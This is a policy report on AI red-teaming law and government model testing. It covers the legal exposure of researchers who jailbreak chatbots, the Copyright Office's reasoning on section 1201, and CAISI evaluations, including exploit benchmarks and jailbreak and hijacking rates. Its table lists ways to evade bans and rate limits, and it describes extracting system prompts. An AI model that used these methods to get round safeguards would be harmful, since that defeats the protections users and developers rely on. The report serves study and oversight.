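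Several experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive doubted that Gold Eagle was needed. Stamos said the private sector was already doing a great job. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security firm Chainguard have each started projects to coordinate repairs. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, thought the worry about confirming flaws was "probably a bit outdated," because organizations had become better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. But he saw an important role for government in telling people about flaws and how to respond. Stamos and Lorenc both work for security companies, and Lorenc's company runs one of the repair projects, so they have some interest in keeping the federal role modest.

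Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, thought the clearinghouse could be valuable if the government ran it well. Her main concerns were that CERT/CC didn't have enough funded analysts for a program of this size and that Treasury lacked CISA's relationships with researchers and vendors. She also warned that a single store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* adds that most private organizations, like the government, lack the basic processes for handling reports. The firm has an interest in saying this because it sells help with those processes, but the backlogs described at the CVE forum support the claim.

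The government had published very little information for judging these arguments. The launch announcement said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritize flaws, but gave no number of reports, confirmed flaws or patches. CISA's August 14 fact sheet described what the software does. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that CISA sees Gold Eagle as a supplement to private efforts. Moussouris urged the government to establish a baseline, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped."

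Even if Gold Eagle works as planned, it probably won't help future researchers in Kuszmar's position. The order refers to "software vulnerabilities" and the distribution of patches. A flaw in an AI company's code could qualify, but there is no patch to distribute for a method of prompting a model to help with malware.

### Proposals for a shared AI flaw database

Several proposals would deal with model behavior more directly. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, called for a standard report form and a center that would pass reports to every company whose systems might share the flaw. The form would record which system and version failed, what happened and how to reproduce it. A researcher could then report a jailbreak once instead of finding a contact at each of eight companies.

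In 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a public database of AI security and safety incidents, and a House bill would have had NIST add AI flaws to its national vulnerability database, but neither proposal became law. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks and other industries already have such centers, which pass warnings among their members, so the AI center might not publish anything.

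The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, gathers mostly news reports of harm. MITRE began a program in 2024 for companies to share reports of AI incidents confidentially, and the leading AI developers exchange information about flaws through the Frontier Model Forum. None of these can make a company respond to an outside researcher.

Models have similar weaknesses, which is the argument for a shared center. CERT/CC's April 2025 warning showed that one group could coordinate a report about many companies' products. A common database would also show which failures keep coming back and how long each company takes to respond. Only the companies can see most of this now.

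The objections are mostly practical. Publishing a jailbreak that still works shows people how to use it. Keeping entries confidential and publishing only some of them would be safer, but the confidential store would be a target, which is also Moussouris's worry about Gold Eagle. Staff would also have to decide what counts as a flaw, and whether a reworded jailbreak is a new one. The CVE program is struggling with volume even though the flaws it catalogs are easier to define, and DEF CON's 2024 event showed how much work each AI report can take. Companies might also report less if they expected regulators or plaintiffs' lawyers to read the entries.

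These are good reasons not to publish every report at once, but weaker reasons to have no center. A fairly cheap first step would be to give CERT/CC more analysts who understand AI and have it route reports of model flaws privately, as it did for Kuszmar. CERT/CC could also publish the number of reports, each company's response time and the share of attacks that still worked six months later. Those figures would not reveal any working attack, and outsiders could use them to check whether companies were fixing what researchers found.

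## Can researchers test AI systems without breaking the law?

Usually they can. Researchers who type prompts into a chatbot from their own accounts are unlikely to face federal charges, even if the company's rules forbid the test. This protection comes from a Justice Department policy and the Copyright Office's reading of one statute, and neither covers every case. Companies can still close a researcher's account, which is the most likely penalty. People who test models for bias have a weaker claim to protection than people who look for security holes.

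### Three sources of risk

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to get information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorization or going beyond the access one has. Victims can also sue if the incident costs them at least $5,000 in a year.

For decades it was unclear whether breaking a website's rules counted as unauthorized access. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, the case of a Georgia police officer who took money to look up a license plate in a police database he had permission to use. The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) explains that the ban on unauthorized access doesn't cover people who misuse data they are allowed to see.

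Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bars people from getting around technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Prosecutors charged Dmitry Sklyarov, the programmer arrested after DEF CON in 2001, under this section. Software is usually copyrighted, so someone who breaks a lock just to examine a program can violate the law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions. One of them covers good-faith security research, but only on a device the researcher lawfully acquired or with the permission of the computer's owner or operator. It therefore does little to protect someone who tests a chatbot on a company's servers without the company's permission.

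Terms of service are the third risk. AI companies often forbid users to bypass safety measures or send requests too quickly. Breaking these rules isn't in itself a crime, but the company can close the account or sue for breach of contract. For example, Midjourney banned Reid Southen after he reported that its image generator was reproducing copyrighted material. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, but the company banned those too and kept the subscription fees. A researcher who needs the same account for other work may decide a test isn't worth the risk.

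### What the Justice Department says it won't charge

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines good faith as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability," in a way designed to avoid harming anyone. Researchers must also use what they learn primarily to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer. The word "primarily" seems to allow secondary aims, such as giving a conference talk.

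The policy also says violating terms of service isn't enough for a federal charge. Someone who uses a false name on a social network that bans pseudonyms, for example, should not face prosecution. The department wants prosecutors to focus on people who had no authorization at all, or who knowingly entered a part of a computer that was closed to them. Its example is a person with access to one email account who reads other users' emails. Calling something research doesn't excuse bad faith, such as finding flaws in order to extort money from the owner.

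Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the Act. If the section advises against the charge, they must inform the deputy attorney general and, in some cases, get the deputy's approval.

This policy is an instruction to prosecutors, not a law, so the department can change it without Congress. It doesn't affect civil suits under the Act, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* warns. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws. The department has archived the 2022 announcement on its website, with a notice that the information may be outdated. That doesn't mean it has withdrawn the policy, but anyone planning to rely on it should check the department's current manual first.

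### Does testing for bias count as security research?

A chatbot that leaks passwords clearly has a "security flaw or vulnerability," but it's much less clear that the phrase covers a serious fault such as recommending smaller loans to people with certain names. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that researchers also test AI for inaccuracy, toxicity and copyright infringement, and that existing protections may not cover this work.

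The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, suggested a broader reading in 2024 when it discussed the copyright exemption for security research, which uses similar wording. It thought a biased or discriminatory output might be a security flaw, because correcting it would make the system safer.

NTIA's reading has some merit, because the methods are often the same. One study that researchers submitted to the Copyright Office used jailbreaks to get answers in 13 forbidden categories, from malware to financial advice, and its technique barely changed from one category to the next. It would be odd for a researcher's legal protection to depend on which question they asked after the jailbreak. But NTIA's reading stretches the meaning of "security" a long way, since almost any bad answer could then count as a vulnerability.

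Whether the work counts as security research makes little difference for most chatbot testing, because researchers are using access they already have. If a researcher asks a bank's assistant the same loan question under 500 different names, a prosecutor would have little to charge. The definition becomes important if she breaks into the bank's server to examine the model that scores applicants. She could at least invoke the 2022 policy if she were looking for a security hole, but she might not be able to if she were looking for discrimination.

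After the copyright decision in 2024, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the Justice Department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws.

### The request for a copyright exemption

The copyright proceeding began when Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to let researchers bypass the safeguards on generative AI models to study bias. Three organizations filed comments asking for the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too: the bug bounty company HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy runs) and OpenPolicy. A group of academics supported them.

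The Justice Department's computer crime section, which prosecutors must consult, sent a letter in April 2024. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), this letter and one from Senator Mark Warner stressed the value of research into whether AI is trustworthy and safe. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the letters also called for specific legal protections.

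The exemption's opponents were an association of app makers, a coalition of copyright owners, and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They argued that the exemption was far too broad and that, for example, it might let people break the locks on films because manufacturers were adding AI to disc players. None of the leading AI developers filed an opposition under its own name.

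In October 2024 Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption. Her main reason was that the methods researchers had described probably didn't violate section 1201.

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why this probably isn't illegal under section 1201 |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirements and bans | Open a new account or use a colleague's | Most district courts have held that entering valid login details doesn't bypass a login system |
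| Limits on the number of requests | Slow down automatically, or switch internet addresses | The limit asks users to hold back, not to supply a key; slowing down is closer to obeying it |
| Safety training and filters | Write jailbreak prompts | The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt |

The reasoning about jailbreaks depends on what counts as a lock. Under section 1201, a lock controls access if a person normally has to supply something, such as a password, to get in. A chatbot's safeguards don't work this way, because anyone with an account can send a prompt and an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get an answer. The safeguards also let through some of what they are supposed to stop, and in one study Perlmutter cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them.

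NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and request limits but not about every jailbreak. Many chatbots have a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions from the developer. NTIA thought that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt would count as getting around a lock if the model had been trained to keep the prompt secret. Perlmutter thought this unlikely. But a system prompt is a specific text that someone wrote and is trying to hide, so extracting one is probably the most plausible basis for a section 1201 suit over a jailbreak.

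Perlmutter also found no evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone's research. One team had limited its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. But the team never said it feared a copyright claim, and it tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

The supporters had also relied on Longpre and colleagues' *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which warns that legal protection alone would not prevent account suspensions. Longpre and colleagues meant this as an argument for protecting accounts as well, but Perlmutter used it as evidence that an exemption would not solve the problem. She also worried that granting an exemption would imply that similar work outside its terms was illegal.

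The Librarian of Congress adopted all of the Register of Copyrights' recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Office's general counsel, Suzanne Wilson, said the refusal to exempt AI security research was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201," as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

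A researcher who receives a legal threat under section 1201 can now point to the Register's analysis. It offers less protection than an exemption, because a court could disagree with it, and Perlmutter limited many of her conclusions to the evidence in front of her. Breaking encryption to study an AI system for bias may still be illegal.

In the next round, now under way, the Copyright Office said on October 28, 2026, that it intended to renew every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which faces opposition. The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office has also grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026)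 doesn't list the subjects of all ten classes, so it doesn't show whether anyone has revived the AI request. If someone has, they will need an example, which the 2024 supporters lacked, of a project that researchers dropped because of section 1201.

### What the June 2026 order changes

Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. It names the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act along with the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud. The text in the Federal Register contains no exception for good-faith research.

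The order does not create any new federal crimes, which only Congress can do. Section 4 covers access that is already illegal, and officials must carry out the order consistently with existing law. The order doesn't mention the 2022 charging policy, so it doesn't revoke that policy. It is also mainly about people who use AI to attack computers, whereas much AI security research involves testing AI systems by attacking them.

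But those two groups overlap more than they used to, because researchers also use AI agents to look for flaws. An agent that a researcher uses to probe a live website may behave much like one used by a thief. The order gives prosecutors a reason to choose a hacking case that involves AI over one that doesn't. If that case involved a researcher, the 2022 policy would be the researcher's main protection, but the order doesn't mention it.

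An exception in section 4 would have reassured researchers, but it would not have given them a defense in court. Like most executive orders, this one says it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

### A chatbot reveals a stranger's conversation

Suppose a researcher has a free account with a public chatbot that stores users' conversations. She tries an oddly formatted prompt, and the chatbot prints a stranger's name and his questions about getting divorced.

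She has probably committed no crime so far, because she didn't intend to see anyone else's data. The second attempt is riskier because she now knows that the prompt can reach data she isn't allowed to see, which is close to the Justice Department's example of reading other users' emails. She could still argue that she had permission to type into the chat box and that the company's own system gave her the data. *Van Buren* doesn't clearly settle whether that argument would work.

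She therefore needs the policy on good-faith research. A leak of private data is clearly a security flaw, so she doesn't have the bias researcher's problem with the definition. The safest way to confirm the leak is to open two accounts, put a made-up secret in one, and try to extract it from the other. This could prove that the leak exists without exposing another stranger's data, although the second account might break the terms of service. She should then stop testing, keep no more of the man's data than she needs for her report, and tell the company privately.

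If she collected 10,000 conversations to show how large the leak is, it would be much harder to describe her work as avoiding harm. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and an associate used a script to gather about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from a badly protected AT&T website and shared them with a journalist. A jury convicted Auernheimer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he was sentenced to 41 months in prison. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The case predates both *Van Buren* and the 2022 policy, so it might go differently now, but collecting data on that scale could still be legally risky.

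A researcher can accept a bounty that the company has advertised, but she is no longer acting in good faith if she demands payment in return for keeping quiet.

Section 1201 is a smaller worry because she used a valid account and typed text. NTIA's argument about system prompts might extend to a stranger's hidden conversation, but the Register's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. Section 4 of the order would matter only if her access was illegal. A prosecutor could then argue that she used AI to get the data, even if the only AI involved was the chatbot she was testing.

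The company has more options than the prosecutor. It can close both accounts or sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The cost of investigating the leak could easily exceed the $5,000 loss that such a suit usually requires. The researcher might well win, but she would have to pay a lawyer to defend her.

### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. Longpre and colleagues propose that AI developers voluntarily make two such promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not take legal action over good-faith, public-interest research if the researcher followed established practices for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not close the researcher's account for doing that research. The researcher in the example would need the technical safe harbor as well as the legal one, because she couldn't check whether the company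 had fixed the leak if it closed her account.

Security companies have pushed in the same direction. HackerOne publishes standard wording that clients can use to authorize good-faith security research, and the Hacking Policy Council drafted the legal language for the proposed copyright exemption. A developer's promise can take effect sooner than a change in the law, but the developer writes the terms. According to Longpre and colleagues, Meta and Anthropic had reserved the right to decide at their "sole discretion" who was acting in good faith. They consider that discretion the most important thing to change, because a company embarrassed by a finding has a reason to doubt the researcher's motives.

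The main argument against safe harbors is that they could become cover for abuse. A company that sees someone asking for malware in 40 different ways can't tell from the prompts whether the person is a researcher or a criminal. If it has to wait for proof, a criminal may get the malware. Perlmutter had a similar concern about letting people bypass controls on servers they had no right to use. She also noted that processing large numbers of AI requests costs money, which could make it harder for companies to keep offering free or cheap services.

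A university or another outside body could vet researchers before they start, so that the company knows which accounts are theirs. The company could also suspend an account immediately if it sees something alarming, as long as someone independent reviews the decision soon afterward. However, vetting favors people with university jobs over independent hackers. An appeals process would help both groups. The company could deal with most of the expense by capping free requests and charging researchers for any above the cap.

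Leaked data is a harder problem, because a researcher acting in good faith can still expose private conversations. A published jailbreak can also help people with bad intentions. Supporters reply that the protection would depend on careful handling of such material. In the studies they submitted to the Copyright Office, researchers had limited the risk by publishing only a few examples or cutting harmful answers short. Rules about data could be stricter, for example by requiring researchers to use test accounts where possible and to stop at the first sign of a real person's information.

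Even a generous safe harbor would bind only the company that offered it. If the stranger's conversation came from a bank's assistant running on the developer's model, the bank could still sue the researcher, and so could the man whose divorce she read about.

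## How does the government get access to unreleased models, and what has it reported?

AI companies give the NIST center early access to their models under voluntary agreements. The center says it had completed more than 40 evaluations under these agreements by May 2026, but it appears to have published only two reports devoted to American models, both in 2024. It has published much more about Chinese models, most of which it can download without asking for access. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told the center to pause its public reports, but new ones came out in July.

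### What the companies agreed to

The center announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Those priorities included loosening control. When Howard Lutnick re-established the center in June 2025, the Commerce Department quoted him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The center has not published the text of the agreements, so outsiders can't see what the renegotiation changed.

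On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized fast innovation.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the terms in general language. CAISI can test a model before and after its release, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to write attack code fails the task even if it could have written it, so these versions let testers measure what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

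Staff from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its founding members came from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The agreements also allow work in classified settings, which testers need if the questions are secret. For example, a test of whether a model reveals nuclear weapons information must have some of that information in its answer key.

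The center shares what it learns with the developer, which can decide whether to change the model. NIST calls these changes "voluntary product improvements." Some of the work is on testing methods as well as particular models. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it will help improve how evaluators test AI.

The announcement doesn't say how long before release the center gets a model, whether a company can object to publication, or what happens if the center finds something alarming. The agreements are voluntary, so a company can withdraw, but outsiders don't know whether it would have to give notice or whether anyone would announce the withdrawal.

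Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the general description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The administration has also withheld key documents about the separate voluntary framework it set up under the June 2026 order, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

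### One evaluation, step by step

CAISI's most detailed recent report is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI would presumably test an unreleased American model in much the same way, but the company would have to supply it.

Evaluators start by identifying a threat, and one threat here was that a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and many users take weeks to install it.

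To test models on tasks that resemble the threat, the center used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 16 milestones, from making V8 crash to running the attacker's own code.

The center ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. To check its setup, it repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published results. Settings can affect scores a good deal. On the mathematics tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

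The center compared GLM-5.2 with a baseline of three American models: Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It had access to versions of these three without the filters that the companies add to their public products. These versions kept any refusals learned in training, so their scores may still understate what the models can do.

The table shows percentage scores on ExploitBench and two other tests. CTF-Archive consists of hacking puzzles, and PortBench measures how well a model rewrites command-line tools in a different programming language.

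| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 | 41.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 | 80.1 |

Mythos Preview clearly led on ExploitBench, where standard errors are about one point. GPT-5.5's lead on CTF-Archive is less certain because standard errors there are nearly three points.

To combine many tests into one number, the center uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model gets an ability score, *a*, and each task a difficulty, *d*. On the scale in the center's charts, the chance that a model solves a task is

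p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400)).

A model that scores 400 points higher than another therefore has 10 times the odds of solving any given task. In an earlier evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The formula implies that if DeepSeek's model had a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 61% chance.

Finally, the center looks for an American model with a similar score and notes when it came out. GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in its own tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, where GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched leading closed models from four to seven months earlier.

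The center also tested safeguards, this time with the American companies' filters on. It sent each model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first unaltered and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. But it never refused during 10 ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without a stated criminal purpose. Refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model because people who run their own copy can remove them.

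The resulting 21-page report is fairly close to a public evaluation. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and ExploitBench and repeat the test. Outsiders can't repeat PortBench or the safeguard tests, because the center keeps those private. They also can't check the American models' scores, because the public versions have their filters on.

Consistent practices for this kind of testing are "only beginning to emerge," according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The agency took comments on draft guidance until March 31, 2026.

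### Biology and chemistry

The center is also supposed to test for biological and chemical risks, but it has published less about them. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, the center asked each model a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did.

The test measured whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was right, so a wrong recipe for growing a dangerous virus could score as high as a correct one. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.2's safeguards are weaker, but it doesn't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon. The report has no test on chemical weapons and includes chemistry only in general science questions.

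Researchers can measure the danger more directly with an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Such studies are slower and more expensive than sending questions to a model because they need human participants and a safe stand-in for the dangerous task. According to NIST, the center has drafted practices for these studies and is taking comments until February 22, 2027.

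The agreements have produced some tests of American models in these areas. OpenAI has said that the American and British institutes studied ChatGPT's abilities in "chemical-biological" and cyber domains, CyberScoop reported. There is good reason to keep some of the results private, since a list of the questions a model answers best would help people who want to misuse it. The center could still publish a model's overall score without the questions, as it did for GLM-5.2.

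### What the published tests found

The two reports on American models came from joint tests with the British institute in late 2024. One covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases, publicly available jailbreaks got around the safeguards the American testers examined. The other, which UK AISI dates to December 18, 2024, covered OpenAI's o1. The model solved 45% of the 40 public hacking challenges the American testers gave it, compared with 35% for the best of the other models they tried. Both models are long out of date, but the reports show that the center could test a named American model before release and publish the scores.

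Since then, the center's detailed reports have been about Chinese models.

| Published | Model | Tests | Result compared with American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 ability benchmarks, plus censorship | 40% on one hacking benchmark; GPT-5 scored 73.5% |
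| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 benchmarks | About 8 months behind |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 9 ability benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | Similar to a model released 6 months earlier |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | 2 hacking tests | Reached step 17 of a 32-step attack; the best reached 28.5 |

The gap was usually much larger in practical work than in exam questions. In figures CAISI published in December 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0% on a general knowledge test, close to Opus 4's 90.2%, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test. But DeepSeek V3.1 solved only 40% of the challenges on a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. Exam scores near the maximum don't distinguish good models from better ones, so they are a poor guide to which model would be more useful to a hacker.

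The choice of tests also explains most of a disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, using tests that included two non-public sets of tasks. The center says it committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick tests that made DeepSeek look bad. That makes its estimate more believable than DeepSeek's, although outsiders have to take its word for the timing.

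The Kimi K3 report was another joint project with the British institute, which provided a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack on this network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed it in one of 10 attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. The network had no defenders and was built to contain a way in, so success there doesn't mean Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran its own code for any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so for about 20.

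The same report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in the earlier assessment. It doesn't explain the difference, so gaps of two or three points may not mean much.

The 2025 DeepSeek report found that DeepSeek's models differed most from American models in security. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. It was also 12 times as likely to be hijacked when working as an agent. These figures come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which opens with Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates."

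The center has published findings that contradict the political message it supports. In 2025 it found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven tests. It also found that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The political framing is a reason to read the press releases carefully, but no one appears to have adjusted the scores to fit it.

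### What outsiders can learn about American models

The center handles the results of its Chinese and American model evaluations differently, in line with its instructions. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs the center to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The center must also assess American systems, but NIST's summary of the plan mentions no requirement to publish those results. NIST's list of the center's updates shows no report devoted to a single American model since the o1 test.

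Outsiders can still learn something about American models from the center's reports on Chinese ones, which use American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives scores for Mythos Preview with its outer filters off, which nobody could have measured without Anthropic's help. It also compares the safeguards on the public versions of several American models with those on Chinese models.

A comparison score doesn't help a bank or hospital much in deciding whether to use a model. The center hasn't published a list of the 40 or more evaluations, the flaws it found, or which of those flaws the companies fixed before release, so a customer can't tell whether a particular American model passed a federal test, failed one or was never tested.

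The British institute shows that a government can publish more. It tested GPT-5.5 on 95 hacking tasks of varying difficulty and reported that the model was among the strongest it had seen, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute has also published results for Mythos Preview. Transformer looked at the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, and found multiple vulnerabilities credited to the British institute but none to the American center. The center may have found vulnerabilities that the companies didn't credit to it, but readers can't know whether it did.

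### Did the White House stop the reports?

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was restricting the center. According to his article, as described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order. The officials were increasingly concerned that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center could still test models and work with other agencies.

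The order gave the NSA and other agencies a large role in testing, and some officials complained that a new group was getting work the center already did. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. In the remarks Gizmodo quotes, she neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

Later accounts described the pause as a complete stop. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about reports that the center had to "cease" publication. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released, he praised the center's work on Chinese models and asked the two officials to let it publish "to the extent possible." In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center "has stopped publishing its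 research."

CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). The Kimi K3 report followed six days later. NIST's list also includes an August release about Z.ai's next model (GLM-5.3), the October advice on control incidents, and the draft on uplift studies.

The pause may have ended by mid-July. The previous model evaluation came out on May 1, so a pause of about five weeks would fit the dates. Alternatively, the pause may never have applied to Chinese models, which would fit the AI Action Plan's instruction to publish. Officials presumably did not want to keep every result about American models secret, since they left the Mythos Preview scores in the GLM-5.2 report.

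Someone edited that report after the center finished it. Its cover is dated July 8, but it gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17. The edit could have been a routine update, and it doesn't show whether the White House reviewed the text.

The pause may have had little visible effect because there were so few reports to stop. By June 2026 the center had gone about 18 months without a report devoted to an American model. The *Journal*'s story still matters because it suggests that White House officials can decide what a scientific agency publishes about AI. Outsiders would not know, for example, if the pause had stopped a planned report on Mythos.

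### Money, staff and leadership

The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It also reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both budget comparisons imply that the British institute has roughly $80–90 million.

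Money probably explains some but not all of the difference in output. The center already has scores for American models and could publish them at little extra cost. Transformer reports that the center's technical staff are widely considered among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI.

The center has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. CyberScoop said no further details were available, though Axios' sources said he had resigned. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

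In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

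Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the center would get more attention, and perhaps more money, if it were closer to the president. Transformer found that the center's tests had little influence on the government's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. The center seems to have tested one of the models a few days before it went offline. Moving the center's leaders closer to the president could bring them into such discussions earlier, but it would also put them under Cairncross, who had reportedly helped order the pause in the center's reports.

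### Does the center depend too much on the companies it tests?

The center needs companies to keep lending it models, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them. A company that disliked a report could send its next model late, leave the safeguards on or stop taking part. The center might therefore soften its findings without being asked. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the policy group Federation of American Scientists, argues that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on evaluations by companies or by vendors that companies choose.

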